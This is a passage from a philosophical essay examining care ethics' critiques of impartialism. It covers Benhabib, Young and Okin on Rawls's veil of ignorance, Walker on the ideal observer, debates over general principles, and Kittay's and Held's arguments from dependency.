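People who attack impartiality sometimes have universality in mind. A moral judgment is universal if the person making it is prepared to apply it to every relevantly similar case, whoever is involved. "Parents should put their own children first" is universal and partial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a racist's claim that the welfare of one race matters more than that of another is also universal and partial, if he thinks everybody ought to agree. We could instead ask whether he would still agree if he belonged to the race he looks down on. He probably would not, but few moral judgments would be accepted from every possible position.

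Generality is also different. A principle is general if it covers many kinds of cases in little detail. "Do not lie" is more general than "Do not lie to a dying patient who asks for the truth", although both can apply to everyone.

Equal respect means taking everyone seriously as a person with claims of her own, which does not require treating everyone alike. A court that jailed every defendant for a year, guilty or innocent, would treat them all alike without respecting them as equals. Cottingham (1998) says in *Impartiality* that the Kantian tradition derives impartiality from fairness and equal respect, and tends to leave open how much partiality is allowed.

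Most care ethicists distrust very general principles, and some doubt that morality rests on principles at all. They are more divided about universality. Noddings rejects it as a test because people's circumstances are rarely similar enough for her to say that others must do what she must do. But Gilligan's highest level is universal in scope, and Held would keep universal rules for areas such as law. Equal respect has wide support. Seyla Benhabib, a political philosopher sympathetic to Gilligan, defends both universality and equal respect. In *Em defesa do universalismo*, a reply to her critics, she cites ethnic cleansing in Bosnia and the crushing of the democratic opposition in China as reasons to keep universal ideals.

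What care ethicists generally reject is impartialism itself. One can reject it and still believe that every person has rights which nobody may ignore.

### Benhabib and the veil of ignorance

Some critics argue that nobody can judge from the standpoint impartialists want us to take. Godwin himself came to see part of the problem. Thomas (2019) reports in *William Godwin* that, in the second edition of his own book, Godwin accepted that the right answer is much harder to find than he had supposed and that reasoning alone does not move anyone to act.

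In *The Generalized and the Concrete Other*, Benhabib distinguishes two ways of seeing another person. We can see her as a *generalized other*, a rational being with the same rights and duties we claim for ourselves, or as a *concrete other*, an individual with her own history, feelings and needs. Benhabib thinks that moral philosophers from Hobbes to Rawls have focused almost entirely on the generalized other.

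Her main target is John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asks what principles people would choose for their society if they knew general facts about the world but did not know their own social position, talents or idea of a good life. None of them could rig the principles in their own favour, so he thinks that the principles they chose would be fair. Benhabib's objection can be set out like this:

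1. To judge a principle impartially, I have to consider it from the point of view of each person it affects.
2. I cannot take another person's point of view unless I know what distinguishes that person from me.
3. Behind the veil, I know nothing that distinguishes any particular person from me.
4. So behind the veil, there are no distinct others whose point of view I could take.
5. So choosing behind the veil is not a way of judging impartially.

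Kohlberg accepted the first premise. He compared reasoning at his highest stage of moral development to a game of moral musical chairs, in which we imagine ourselves in each seat in turn. Benhabib objects that the veil of ignorance hides what distinguishes people from one another, so we have no distinct perspectives to imagine.

Rawls's defenders can question the second premise. People behind the veil know that some members of their society will be poor, devout or disabled, though not which ones, and this may be enough for them to consider how a principle would affect people in those positions. Rawls also meant the veil only for choosing the most general principles of social justice. Benhabib's argument is much stronger against Kohlberg, who applied his method to individual dilemmas. For example, whether Heinz should steal the drug may depend on what his wife wants, and he cannot find that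 out by thinking about wives in general.

Benhabib keeps the first premise and asks how real people could satisfy it. The philosopher Nancy Fraser reads Benhabib as arguing that universalist theories can meet their own tests only if they replace solitary reasoning with dialogue and pay attention to concrete others. Fraser was not fully persuaded by how Benhabib connects these steps. One difficulty is that babies and many people with severe cognitive disabilities cannot take part in a dialogue. Someone has to speak for them and must again imagine a point of view that is not her own.

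### Young on difference and power

Benhabib calls traditional theories *substitutionalist*, because they take the experience of one group, usually white men with property or a profession, as the experience of human beings in general. She wants a better universalism. Iris Marion Young, in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), argues that we should give up the ideal of impartiality altogether:

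1. Everyone reasons from a social position, which depends on such things as class, race, sex and age.
2. A fully impartial person would have to stand outside all these positions and understand every one of them.
3. Nobody can stand outside every position, or fully empathise with someone whose position is very different from her own.
4. So nobody is fully impartial.
5. People who think they are impartial are therefore likely to mistake their own outlook for a neutral one.
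6. The people whose claims to impartiality carry most weight are judges, officials and others who already have power.
7. So the ideal of impartiality conceals differences between people and gives the views of the powerful more authority.

Suppose managers who have never missed work to look after a sick child decide that promotions should depend on unbroken service. Their rule does not mention sex or family, and they apply it to everybody. When a mother complains, she seems to be arguing for her own interests, while the managers seem to be defending a neutral standard.

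Young thinks the ideal of impartiality suppresses difference even when nobody abuses it. The impartial reasoner is supposed to disregard the details of a situation, set her feelings aside and arrive at a single judgment on behalf of many different people. Young also thinks nobody would have a motive to resolve a moral dilemma without a passionate interest in the outcome.

Her third premise is plausible because of the word "fully". We cannot completely understand what someone else's position is like, but we can understand it better or worse, and a judge who tries will usually do better than one who does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that we could aim for an impartiality that draws on as many points of view as possible, instead of one that belongs to no point of view. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen calls this *open impartiality*. He complains that Rawls's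 veil does too little to correct a whole society's prejudices, since everyone behind it is choosing for that society, and he wants us to consider how our values look to people far away.

There is surely a good deal of truth in Young's claims about how power works in institutions, but it does not follow that we should abandon the ideal of impartiality. The managers' rule is objectionable because it fits their own lives and ignores the lives of people who look after children, which means the managers were not impartial enough. Young could reply that the remedy is to give those people a say in the decision, not to tell the managers to try harder to be neutral. She may well be right about the remedy, but the usual reason for giving people a say is that their interests matter as much as the managers' do.

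### Walker and the ideal observer

Other impartialists appeal to an imaginary judge. In 1952, Roderick Firth proposed the *ideal observer* theory, in which moral judgments are the judgments that would be made by an ideal being who knows all the relevant non-moral facts, has no particular interests and feels no emotions. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, similarly imagined an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought.

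Margaret Urban Walker, in her 1991 article "Partial Consideration", doubts that such a being could guide human beings. Her case can be put in this way:

1. We can follow the ideal observer only if we can work out what it would conclude.
2. We lack its knowledge and its powers of reasoning, and we cannot set aside all our own concerns.
3. So we cannot reliably work out what it would conclude.
4. Even if we could, the observer has no life among the people concerned, and its judgments may be irrelevant to how people who do have such lives ought to live.
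5. So the ideal observer is not a suitable guide for us.

The fourth step does not depend on our ignorance. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions Walker's remark that we often say people have to live with their decisions, but it would sound very odd to say this of God. A woman who decides whether to move her father into a nursing home, for example, has to live with her decision as his daughter.

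The steps about our ignorance are less damaging than they look. In a 2006 reply that cites "Partial Consideration", Jason Kawall argues that many other moral theories face the same worries and that the worries reveal no real flaw in any of them. A theory can be correct about what makes an act right even if we often cannot tell which acts are right. For example, the equal-weight rule could be true even though nobody can foresee all the consequences of an act. But an impartialist who relies on this defence can no longer tell people to settle their disputes by taking up the observer's standpoint.

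A defender of the theory could answer Walker's point about living with decisions by saying that the observer knows about the daughter's future and takes it into account. This reply seems right, but it leaves open whether a being without feelings or attachments could understand why her future with her father matters. Richard Brandt doubted that a wholly disinterested being would support any moral system. We could make the observer compassionate and wise, but then we would have to be fairly wise ourselves to know what it would say. C. D. Broad complained that the theory is circular if we define the observer simply as a being that always judges correctly.

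### Okin's defence of the veil

In *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), the feminist political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argues that critics misread Rawls, and that reasoning behind his veil of ignorance demands a lot of our feelings. Rawls describes the people behind the veil as self-interested, but none of them knows which person she will turn out to be. To protect herself, each has to consider what the principles would mean for every person in turn. A man who does not know his sex, for example, has to think seriously about pregnancy. Each person therefore reasons much as if she cared about everyone equally.

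On Okin's reading, the veil of ignorance hides which person I am but not how people differ. This directly answers Benhabib's claim that distinct others disappear. An atheist who uses the veil has to imagine a devout person's life from the inside, and a devout person has to imagine an atheist's. Okin says this takes empathy and a willingness to listen to people very unlike oneself.

But if we need to listen to other people before we can use the veil properly, Okin has accepted much of what Benhabib wanted. One person may make the choice alone, but much of the knowledge it requires has to come from conversation. Rawls invented the veil, yet as Okin and others pointed out, *A Theory of Justice* pays little attention to justice inside the family and often treats people as "heads of households". This suggests that even a careful, fair-minded thinker can easily overlook how his principles would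 affect a wife who depends on her husband's income.

### Friedman's proposal

In her 1989 article "The Impracticality of Impartiality", Marilyn Friedman argues that even if someone reached a completely impartial standpoint, no one, including that person, could independently confirm it. We may feel impartial only because we have not noticed our bias. She suggests that we stop aiming for complete impartiality and try to remove particular biases we can name, such as racism or favouritism towards relatives. We can often find these by talking to the people they affect.

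A professor on a hiring committee can work toward impartiality without seeing the world as an ideal observer would. She can leave the room when the committee discusses her daughter's application, and the committee can remove names from the other applications to reduce the effects of racial and sexual prejudice. It can then compare its choices with and without the names to get some idea of whether removing them worked.

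Friedman's approach fits what we know about unconscious prejudice. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that people may sincerely adopt impartial rules and then apply them in a biased way without realising it. It concludes that we cannot be perfectly impartial but should still try to get closer. Friedman's method lets us make progress without knowing how far we are from perfection. But it cannot correct a bias that nobody has noticed, and people with little power may find it hard to get the biases that affect them onto the list.

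The method also requires some prior agreement about what counts as a bias. Almost everyone agrees that a mother's preference for her own daughter has no place in a hiring decision. Most of us see nothing to correct when the same mother reads her daughter a bedtime story, even if another child would enjoy it a little more, but someone who applied the equal-weight rule to every decision would see a bias. We cannot use Friedman's proposal to decide who is right, because we have to know which preferences are biases before we can remove them.

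## Whether moral reasons can be captured in general principles

Many care ethicists doubt that any principle could distinguish biases from legitimate preferences by settling when a mother may put her own child first. They think that what we owe someone depends on who that person is and on our history with them, and that a general rule leaves out too much of this.

Collins (2017), in *Care Ethics: The Four Key Claims*, defines a principle as an "if, then" statement with an instruction in its second half, such as "if you've made a promise, then keep it". Care ethicists object that the first half is always too general. In full, the argument is this:

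1. What I owe a person depends on details of that person and of our shared history.
2. No general "if" clause can capture all those details.
3. So no general principle states my full reason for acting.
4. Only the full reason for an act justifies it.
5. So general principles do not justify what I do for particular people.

Held gives the example of honouring one's father. An impartialist, she says, would explain that everyone ought to honour their father, other things being equal. She instead explains that you probably ought to honour this man because he helped bring you up over many years. She thinks the reason to honour him comes from these two people and their relation, not from the principle. Someone whose father left when she was a baby may not owe him this honour.

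This resembles the particularism of the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who holds that a reason for an act in one situation can count against an act of the same type in another. A remark's being funny is a reason to make it at a party but perhaps not at a funeral. Collins (2015) points out in *Scepticism about Principles* that some care ethicists go further. Dancy allows that the same reason can occur in two situations, whereas they hold that a reason belongs to one person or situation and could not occur in any other.

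### Abraham and Manlius

In the Book of Genesis, God orders Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, and Abraham prepares to obey. The philosopher Søren Kierkegaard thought that Abraham's duty to God stood above a father's ethical duty to love his son. Noddings finds this horrendous. A mother in Abraham's place, she says, would respond to the fear and trust of the child in front of her. She would not give him up for God, for the greatest good or to save ten other people, but would look for another way.

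The story of Abraham and Isaac is an odd example for Noddings to use against principles. Abraham was obeying an order that God gave to him alone, about one boy. "Parents must not kill their children" is a very general principle, and it would have forbidden Abraham to kill Isaac. Kierkegaard identified the ethical with the universal, which on his account also forbade the killing. Noddings can treat the story as a warning against principles only because she classes God and principles together, as abstractions in which people seek security. The story does support her claim that devotion to something remote can stop us from seeing the person in front of us.

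Her other example fits better. The Roman commander Manlius laid down harsh rules for his legions and had his own son executed for leaving camp to fight an enemy in single combat. Noddings asks why he did not think concretely before he made the rule. A carer would picture people she loves among those who might break it, and since she would not inflict death on her own child, a stranger might also be spared. But this is advice about how to make better rules. It resembles Okin's advice to imagine oneself in every position a principle affects, except that Noddings imagines her family there.

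### Deliberation and justification

Collins separates two claims that care ethicists make about principles. One is about *deliberation*, how we think when deciding what to do, and the other is about *justification*, the reasons that make an act right whether or not we think of them. If I see a toddler drowning in a shallow pond, I should think only that she is drowning and that I must act. My justification might include the value of human life, but it would be foolish to stand there considering it.

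Much of what care ethicists have written supports only the claim about deliberation. Noddings describes a Ms. Brown who has promised to go to the symphony with her husband, but their child falls ill and wants her to stay at home. She thinks it over, looks again at the two people she cares for, and stays with the child. Noddings says slogans such as "Put your child first!" are useless because the husband must sometimes come first. She also complains that elaborate moral schemes absorb us in a kind of game and distract us from people's troubles. The political theorist Selma Sevenhuijsen describes moral deliberation as looking at an issue from different perspectives. None of this rules out a principle that explains why Ms. Brown chose well.

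Held's example of the father is about justification, and so is part of Noddings's case against universal judgments. To say that two people in similar situations must do the same thing, we have to find what the situations have in common. Noddings thinks that in doing so we often discard the feature that made one of them difficult. Two people facing what looks like the same decision have different histories, projects and ideals, so it may be right for one to do what the other should not. This is a claim about which acts are right, and it would hold however they reached their decisions.

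Stark (2010), in *Abstraction and Justification in Moral Theory*, argues that critics of principles often slide from one claim to the other. She adds a third level, at which we argue for a standard of rightness. A utilitarian might hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, and defend this standard by arguing that only happiness is good as an end. He could still advise people to deliberate like Kantians if that made them happiest. Stark thinks that Alison Jaggar overlooks these differences when she complains that devices such as Rawls's veil of ignorance make us treat people as representatives of humanity. Rawls meant the veil only for choosing principles, and citizens need the information it hides when they apply those principles.

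Stark accuses Benhabib of the same confusion. This seems a fair defence of Rawls, but it does not help Kohlberg, whose method was meant for individual dilemmas.

### Blum on seeing what someone needs

Blum (1988), in *Gilligan and Kohlberg*, offers the most careful account of how Gilligan's view departs from impartialism. He finds seven differences.

| | Kohlberg | Gilligan |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Steps back from her own situation | Acts as someone with a particular history and ties |
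| The other person | Matters morally for features that others could share | Matters as this individual |
| Knowing the other person | An ordinary matter of fact | A difficult moral task |
| The agent's ties | Secondary to the laws her own reason gives her | Partly given, and not all of her choosing |
| Emotion | Plays little part in finding or doing what is right | Is bound up with knowing what to do |
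| The right act | Right for anyone in the same situation | May be the fitting response for one person only |
| The basis of morality | Commitment to right action and principle | A direct connection between people |

Gilligan holds that a mature person needs both impartiality and care, so Blum does not think she wants to replace one with the other. His own argument concerns the difficulty of knowing another person. An impartialist might say that a caring parent is really applying a principle, such as "Protect children from harm", even if she never puts it into words. Blum asks what applying that principle would involve.

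Suppose two adults watching children play in a park both accept the principle that children should be protected from harm. One notices that a child is getting too rough and may hurt another child, while the second sees only a game. The principle does not help the second adult, because he does not realise that it applies. Even a parent who knows that it applies may not know what to do. A father whose daughter has hit her younger brother has to consider whether stepping in would stop the children from learning to settle things themselves, and whether punishing her would confirm her recent complaint that he favours the boy. To decide, he has to know these two children well, and Blum thinks he can do so only if he cares about them.

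Carse (1991), in *The 'Voice of Care'*, makes a similar point about kindness. Offering to pick up someone's dropped groceries may be helpful or meddlesome, depending on the person. We could add a rule for telling which, but we would then have to recognise when that rule applied, so at some point a person simply has to see how to act in the situation.

An impartialist may grant all this and still deny that seeing is a *moral* achievement. A good lifeguard needs sharp eyes, but we do not usually count eyesight among the virtues. Blum replies that defining "moral" as "impartial" and then excluding everything else begs the question. A better reply appeals to how we blame people. We would excuse the second adult in the park if he missed the danger because he had lost his glasses, but not if he missed it because other people's children bore him. Failing to notice a need is often a failure of concern,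 and in such cases noticing it is to someone's moral credit.

Blum's argument shows that a person could accept all the right principles and still be a poor parent because he never saw when they applied, but not that the principles are false or unnecessary. "Protect children from harm" may still be the reason the adult who notices the rough play should step in. Blum accepts this and says that universal principles and care for particular people both have a role, though he adds that a friend can act well out of direct concern, without applying any principle.

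### Is the reason really unique?

The claim about justification therefore needs its own support, and Held's example does not support it very well. Her reason for honouring this father is that he helped bring you up over many years. Many other fathers have done the same, and their children seem to have the same sort of reason. Held has replaced a crude principle, that everyone should honour their father, with a better one about honouring the people who brought us up.

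She could add details. Perhaps he worked nights so that his daughter could go to university, and never mentioned it. But if all of this had happened in exactly the same way in another family, it would be very hard to believe that only one of the daughters had a reason to honour her father. However many details we add, the reason would hold for anyone with exactly the same history. The argument from particularity therefore counts against *general* principles but not against *universal* ones, which can be as detailed as we like.

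A care ethicist may answer that this misses the point, because the first daughter owes honour to *him* and could not meet that obligation by honouring the other man. This is true and important, but a universal principle can allow for it. "Honour the person who brought you up" directs each of us to someone different, just as "keep your promises" requires me to pay the person I promised to pay, not someone equally deserving.

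The fourth step of the argument is also doubtful. If I drive a friend to the airport because I promised to, the promise justifies the trip. It would not if I were drunk or my child needed a doctor. A complete statement of my reason might have to mention that I am sober and that my child is well, along with countless other things that have not gone wrong. But we do not normally require a reason to include all of these in order to justify an act.

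Carse defends the care ethicists differently, by denying that the impartial standpoint has any special authority to justify moral judgments. She says that a principle is valid only so far as the decisions based on it are good, and that we have to judge those decisions by looking at particulars. She is partly right, since a principle that led to monstrous decisions would be a bad one. But testing principles against cases shows only how we find out which principles to accept. We also learn the law of gravity by observing particular falling objects, and the law still explains why they fall.

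Held's most defensible claim may be about the order of explanation. On her view, the principle that we should honour those who brought us up summarises what many sons and daughters owe their parents, and none of them owes it *because* of the principle. An impartialist can reject this, but the example of the father does not settle who is right.

### Two patients and one hour

Collins accepts that people should not deliberate by principle alone, and that care ethicists are right to recommend sympathy. She gives three reasons for keeping principles too. Sympathy and principles are compatible, as many virtue ethicists, utilitarians and Kantians already recognise. Principles can guide us when we sympathise equally with two people. They can also rightly overrule sympathy, which may make us overlook everything except the person we are sympathising with. One of her examples is a nurse who has to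 divide her time between patients.

Suppose Ruth, a nurse, has an hour left in her shift. Mrs Adeyemi, who is 46, learned this morning that her cancer has spread. Mr Hale, who is 81, had a hip operation yesterday. Mrs Adeyemi is crying, so Ruth goes to her first. By listening, Ruth learns that Mrs Adeyemi wants to work out what to say to her son, who is visiting that evening, and doesn't want to hear about treatments. They talk for fifty minutes, and Mrs Adeyemi is grateful. In the last ten minutes, Mr Hale tells Ruth that he is fine and that she should see to the others. She gives him his painkillers and leaves. He has drunk nothing since breakfast because he cannot reach his cup, and the skin on his heel has begun to break down from lying still.

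Ruth's close attention to the person in front of her gave her no reason to leave and see someone else. Noddings could say that Ruth should have attended to both patients before deciding, as Ms. Brown did. Suppose she spends five minutes with each and notices the cup and the heel. She now feels the pull of both needs, but she still has to divide the remaining fifty minutes. If she follows the stronger pull, Mr Hale will probably lose out, because he is so easy to overlook. If she decides that the heel is urgent but the conversation can wait a little, she has a reason that would apply to any two patients.

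Suppose Ruth follows the principle that she should first meet the needs that will cause lasting harm if she delays, and then divide the remaining time by need, regardless of who is better company or asks more loudly. After her two short visits, she spends fifteen minutes giving Mr Hale water, moving him and dressing his heel, which leaves thirty-five minutes for Mrs Adeyemi. The principle corrects for Mr Hale's politeness, but Ruth could not have applied it without paying attention. She had to see that he was not fine, and to learn that Mrs Adeyemi wanted to talk about her son.

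The principle does not settle every case. If the son were due in ten minutes, Mrs Adeyemi's need could not wait either, and what she says to him may stay with them both. Ruth would have to use her judgment or look for a way to avoid the choice, as Amy might, perhaps by asking a colleague to see to Mr Hale. But a principle that leaves some cases unsettled can still be useful in others.

### Treating like cases alike

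If a nurse gave one patient an hour on Monday and ignored an equally needy patient on Tuesday, the second patient could ask what the difference was. Impartialists think it is a basic requirement of morality that we treat cases alike if they are alike in relevant ways. Noddings seems to reject this requirement along with universal judgments, but this may not be a real disagreement. Someone who thinks no two cases are ever alike in relevant ways meets the requirement automatically.

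A nurse who thought that no two cases were alike could not learn from experience, because that requires recognising that today's patient is like last month's. People also need comparisons to complain about unfair treatment. Blum imagines a daughter who thinks that her father favours her brother, and her complaint makes sense only if we can compare how he treats the two of them. If the father answered only that each child is unique, he would be avoiding the question. Held, herself a care ethicist, writes in a passage Collins quotes that "to argue that no two cases are ever alike is to invite moral chaos."

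Care ethicists can say that we are too quick to think cases are alike, especially when we have not spoken to the people involved. This is sensible, and an impartialist can agree with it. It does not require care ethicists to say that cases are never alike.

### Is care ethics too vague?

Critics also complain that care ethics gives no guidance. Noddings tells us that Ms. Brown stays with her child, but she offers no reason that would help another mother decide. Noddings makes much the same complaint about W. D. Ross, who held that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, each of which binds us unless another outweighs it. She says his theory gives "no real guidance" in concrete situations, because other things are rarely equal. But Ross does at least list the duties to weigh.

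In a paper on nursing ethics, Edwards (2009) examines versions of care ethics by Gilligan, Tronto and Chris Gastmans. He concludes that care ethics is least plausible where it is most distinctive. He thinks its more plausible versions are not different enough from the "four principles" approach, and no better than it. That approach holds that health workers should respect patients' choices, do good, avoid harm and be just.

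Some care ethicists are happy to leave their view without a formula. In *The Core of Care Ethics* (2015), Collins cites Marian Barnes, who says that care ethics came from people responding to messy dilemmas, not from people seeking principles through logical argument. Collins replies that without some central commitment, nobody could tell whether a new claim belongs to care ethics or conflicts with it. Held is wary of simple principles, but she says that we need objective standards for the care of children and the health of citizens. She adds that we already teach children, without mentioning the categorical imperative, to treat others fairly and not to harm them.

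Care ethicists accept more principles than their criticisms suggest. Noddings allows that rules are useful in everyday dealings with colleagues, though not decisive in a crisis. She also proposes two criteria of obligation. The first is that I must respond as a carer to anyone who is in relation with me or has addressed me, and who can respond to my care. The second is that my obligation is stronger the more the relation can grow and the sooner the other person will be able to respond.

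Noddings applies these criteria to abortion. If she were pregnant by a man she loved, she says, she could not destroy the embryo. If her grown daughter were pregnant, miserable and unsure who the father was, she would want to relieve her daughter's pain and would see no obstacle to an abortion. These are opposite responses to embryos at the same stage, as we would expect from someone who distrusts principles. But she then derives a law for everybody, under which abortion would be freely available in the first three months, subject to medical decision in the next three, and banned in the last three, when the fetus is close to being able to respond.

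Other principles that care ethicists accept are too thin to guide anyone. Tronto considers the principle that "one should care", and Noddings the principle that we should always act to establish, maintain or enhance caring relations. Both think these principles are true but explain very little. Collins points to richer ones, including Engster's principle that we should provide care as locally and personally as possible, and help people to care for themselves where they can. Kittay has a principle of social responsibility for care, and Collins has one about meeting important interests when doing so is not too burdensome.

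Stark considers this a large concession. If care ethicists and their opponents both use principles and attend to details, they differ only in how cautiously they apply the principles, and no sensible defender of principles recommends applying them recklessly. She is right about the form of moral reasons, but a general principle can still be partial. Under Noddings's criteria, which apply to everyone, each of us should put people already in relation with us ahead of people who are not. A care ethicist can therefore give up the argument from particularity and still object to impartialism.

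## Dependency, exploitation and the relation of care to justice

Many care ethicists complain that moral and political philosophers have written as though nobody depended on care. A newborn baby dies unless someone feeds it and keeps it warm. Most people need looking after again when they are ill or very old, and some need it all their lives. Care ethicists who make this complaint think the omission is serious, because the independent adults in these philosophers' theories would not exist if nobody had looked after them as children.

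### The argument from dependency

Eva Kittay has developed this argument most fully. Her daughter Sesha has cerebral palsy, severe intellectual disability and seizures, and cannot speak, read or walk without help. Kittay (2011), in *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*, writes that Sesha loves music, bathing, good food and people, and will almost certainly always depend on others completely. In a 2001 review of Kittay's *Love's Labor* in The New York Review of Books, Martha Nussbaum wrote that both parents had demanding jobs, spent long hours looking after Sesha and paid a full-time carer. They still needed more help whenever Sesha was ill, because she could not tell them where it hurt.

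Kittay calls the labour of looking after people who cannot look after themselves *dependency work*. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone depends on other people's care in childhood, and many people do so again later.
2. People who do dependency work have less time to earn a living, so they often come to depend on someone else in turn.
3. Many philosophers ask what terms of cooperation would be acceptable to free and equal adults who can all contribute to society throughout their lives.
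4. Terms chosen for such adults need not provide for dependants or for the people who look after them.
5. But no society could last, or have any adults to make agreements, unless someone did dependency work.
6. So theories of this kind rely on work for which they make no provision, and they need a principle about care.

Her main target is Rawls. In describing the choice of principles, he assumed that all citizens are fully cooperating members of society over a complete life, and he postponed the problem of severe disability. So even behind his veil of ignorance, people know that they will not turn out to be Sesha. *Kittay's critique of Rawls*, a set of University of Waterloo lecture notes, compares this to designing justice for a world of healthy adults of working age. Rawls also measures how well off people are by a list of "primary goods", such as liberties, opportunities and income. Care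 is not on the list, so a paralysed man with a good pension and nobody to wash him would count as well off.

Kittay adds care to Rawls's list of primary goods. She also adds a third principle to his two, which protect equal liberties and limit inequality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes hers as beginning "To each according to his or her need". Under this principle, people should contribute according to their capacity for care, and social institutions must give carers the resources and opportunities they need. Her model is the doula, who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby. The baby cannot return the mother's care, so other people should support her. Kittay proposes that the state pay all carers, much as it pays unemployment benefit.

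The first step of Kittay's argument clearly holds for infants, but disability activists dispute how far it applies to disabled adults. Michael Oliver, whom Kittay quotes, held that economic and social forces create much of their dependence. Judy Heumann, a founder of the Independent Living Movement, defined independence as making one's own decisions, whoever does the physical work. On this view, an assistant who lifts a man into his wheelchair is rather like a prosthesis. Kittay objects that this ideal leaves out people who cannot make such decisions, and that it turns the assistant into an instrument of someone else's independence. Both sides have a point, because a ramp may end one man's need for help with the stairs, but changes of that kind would not enable Sesha to live alone.

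The fourth step is more doubtful. The Patheos blog essay *For Mother's Day* draws on Okin's reading of Rawls to argue that Kittay's additions are unnecessary, because Rawls already gives loving parents a large part in children's moral development. But that role seems to support Kittay. If children acquire a sense of justice because their parents love them, Rawls's society relies on the parents' work, and it is fair to ask what that society owes them.

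A better reply would be to thicken the veil of ignorance so that people did not know whether they would be Sesha, Sesha's mother or a healthy bachelor. They would then have good reason to choose something like Kittay's principle. But this would correct Rawls's theory by making it more impartial. Utilitarians do not need the correction, because they do not base morality on an agreement and already count Sesha's pleasure in music as equal to anyone else's similar pleasure. The argument from dependency therefore damages theories that confine justice to people who can cooperate for mutual advantage, but it does not refute impartialism in general.

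### Baier on trust between unequals

Annette Baier thinks that agreement between equals is a poor model even for many dealings between adults. In a passage Kittay quotes, Baier complains that philosophers "promote" the weak to a pretended equality by treating children as future adults and dying people as continuations of their stronger selves. She grants that this pretence often protects weaker people. But it offers little guidance on how to treat someone with much more or much less power than we have.

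Baier makes trust central to morality because it covers relations between unequal people, including relations that nobody chose, such as a baby's with its parents. Trust, roughly as she means it, is what a patient under anaesthetic places in her surgeon. The patient cannot bargain with him and has to leave her body in his care and count on his good will.

Trust can also be a means of exploitation. In her 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust", Baier proposes a test for this. A trust relationship is morally bad to the extent that one person relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew of this reliance. Suppose a husband relies on his wife's belief that she could not manage without him. If she discovered that he was counting on this belief, she might well give it up.

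Held thinks trust is too limited to be the central moral idea, because people can have trustworthy intentions and still fail to provide care. A sick man may trust his neighbours completely but go hungry because none of them can cook.

### Does justice depend on care?

Held makes a stronger claim than Kittay or Baier, that care is the most basic moral value. Part of her case is an argument about what depends on what:

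1. There can be care without justice, since families have raised children for centuries with very little justice at home.
2. There can be no justice without care, since without care no child would survive and there would be nobody to treat justly.
3. So care is prior to justice.
4. So care is the more basic value, and justice belongs within a wider network of caring relations.

The argument moves from causal priority to moral priority. Food is also causally prior to justice, but nobody concludes that nutrition is the most basic moral value. It is also unclear whether the care children need to survive is the care that Held values, since a resentful relative can keep a baby alive. Held can partly answer this objection, because she points out that children who get the necessities without human warmth develop badly, if at all.

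Her first step is true only of rather insecure care. A mother in slavery could love her child and raise him well until their owner sold him. Good care over many years usually requires some protection from other people's power, so care depends on justice too.

Held recognizes that a causal argument is not enough, and says that care is also more inclusive as a value. She argues that people have to care about one another to some extent before they will bother to respect anyone's rights. She also says that a satisfactory moral theory needs some caring concern for *all* other human beings. Impartialists could welcome this, although some concern for everyone is much less than equal concern.

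Baier makes a more modest argument from causes to morality. In her 1985 essay "What Do Women Want in a Moral Theory?", she suggests that a decent morality should not depend for its stability on forces to which it gives no moral recognition. Philosophers have failed to give care this recognition. Held cites David Heyd, who wrote in 1982 that a mother's sacrifice for her child belongs to a sphere of instinctive feelings "which lie outside morality". If Baier is right, anyone whose theory relies on such sacrifices has to say when they are admirable, when they are too great and what other people owe the mother. This seems a convincing reason to include care in morality, but it does not show that care ranks above justice.

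### Virtues formed under subordination

Several feminist philosophers think care ethicists have been far too trusting of carers' traits. Friedrich Nietzsche claimed that oppressed people make virtues of their submissiveness, and critics have accused care ethics of being a "slave morality" of this kind. Bill Puka argued in 1990 that Gilligan's levels look less like moral growth than like ways of coping with sexism. A woman at the second level, who thinks goodness means sacrificing herself, may have learned this from people who benefit from her sacrifices. Claudia Card, in *Caring and Evil* (1990), warned that Noddings's ethic was in danger of "valorizing relationships in which carers are seriously abused".

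A trait can have a bad origin and still be valuable, as when a prisoner learns patience in jail. Kittay says that subordinated people may notice values that everyone else has missed, and that unless they hold on to these values, they may adopt the ones that kept them down when they gain power. She asks what happens to the people who wash and dress others if disabled people and women both come to admire independence above all.

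This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that caring traits are worthless, but Puka and Card need not claim that. A woman who grew up with a violent father may be quick to notice other people's moods and may also feel that she has no right to refuse them anything. She should keep the first trait and lose the second. She learned both from her upbringing, so she cannot tell which to keep just by asking what feels caring.

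Sarah Hoagland objects to Noddings's use of mother and child as a model for other relationships, because a mother has far more power than her small child and expects little in return. If a baby does its part in Noddings's caring relation by smiling, a man who smiles when his wife brings his dinner would seem to have done his part too. Mendus (1993), in *Different Voices, Still Lives*, follows the political theorist Mary Dietz in adding that citizens are not intimate as mother and child are, and that no citizen has a mother's authority over another.

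Noddings replied in 1990 that caring does not make continuous demands on one party, and that she expects everyone to act as a carer, men included. Held defends the model of mother and child as an exercise of the imagination. She thinks that people who are seriously ill or know very little about a decision may do better to ask how a good parent would treat them than what independent bargainers would accept, though she does not think that citizens are children. This is sensible, but we have to decide who is capable of running their own life before we know when to use the model.

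Carers can also dominate the people they look after. In *Rethinking Feminist Ethics* (1998), Koehn returns to the myth of Demeter and asks what her daughter Persephone wanted. In many versions, Persephone can go home for good only if she eats nothing in the underworld, and she chooses to eat some pomegranate seeds. Koehn suggests that she may have wanted some distance from her mother. Demeter, convinced that she is right to rescue her daughter, is ready to kill every living thing on earth. Koehn concludes that people who receive care must be able to contest it, and that principles are needed to guarantee that they can.

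Joan Tronto looks beyond the relationship between carer and cared-for. She uses the phrase "privileged irresponsibility" to describe well-off people who pay others to do their caring work and then take no responsibility for whether it is adequate. In *The Moral Harm of the Global Heart Transplant* (2014), Kittay describes women who leave poorer countries to look after children and frail old people in richer ones. The money they send home matters to their countries, but their absence leaves a "care deficit" there. A couple who employ such a woman may be attentive to her and remember her birthday without ever asking who is looking after her children.

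Tronto criticises a social position that allows people to ignore how care work gets done. A philosopher who looked only at the relation between the couple and their nanny could easily miss this. Paying for care is not itself the fault, since Sesha's parents do it too.

### Joan and Martin

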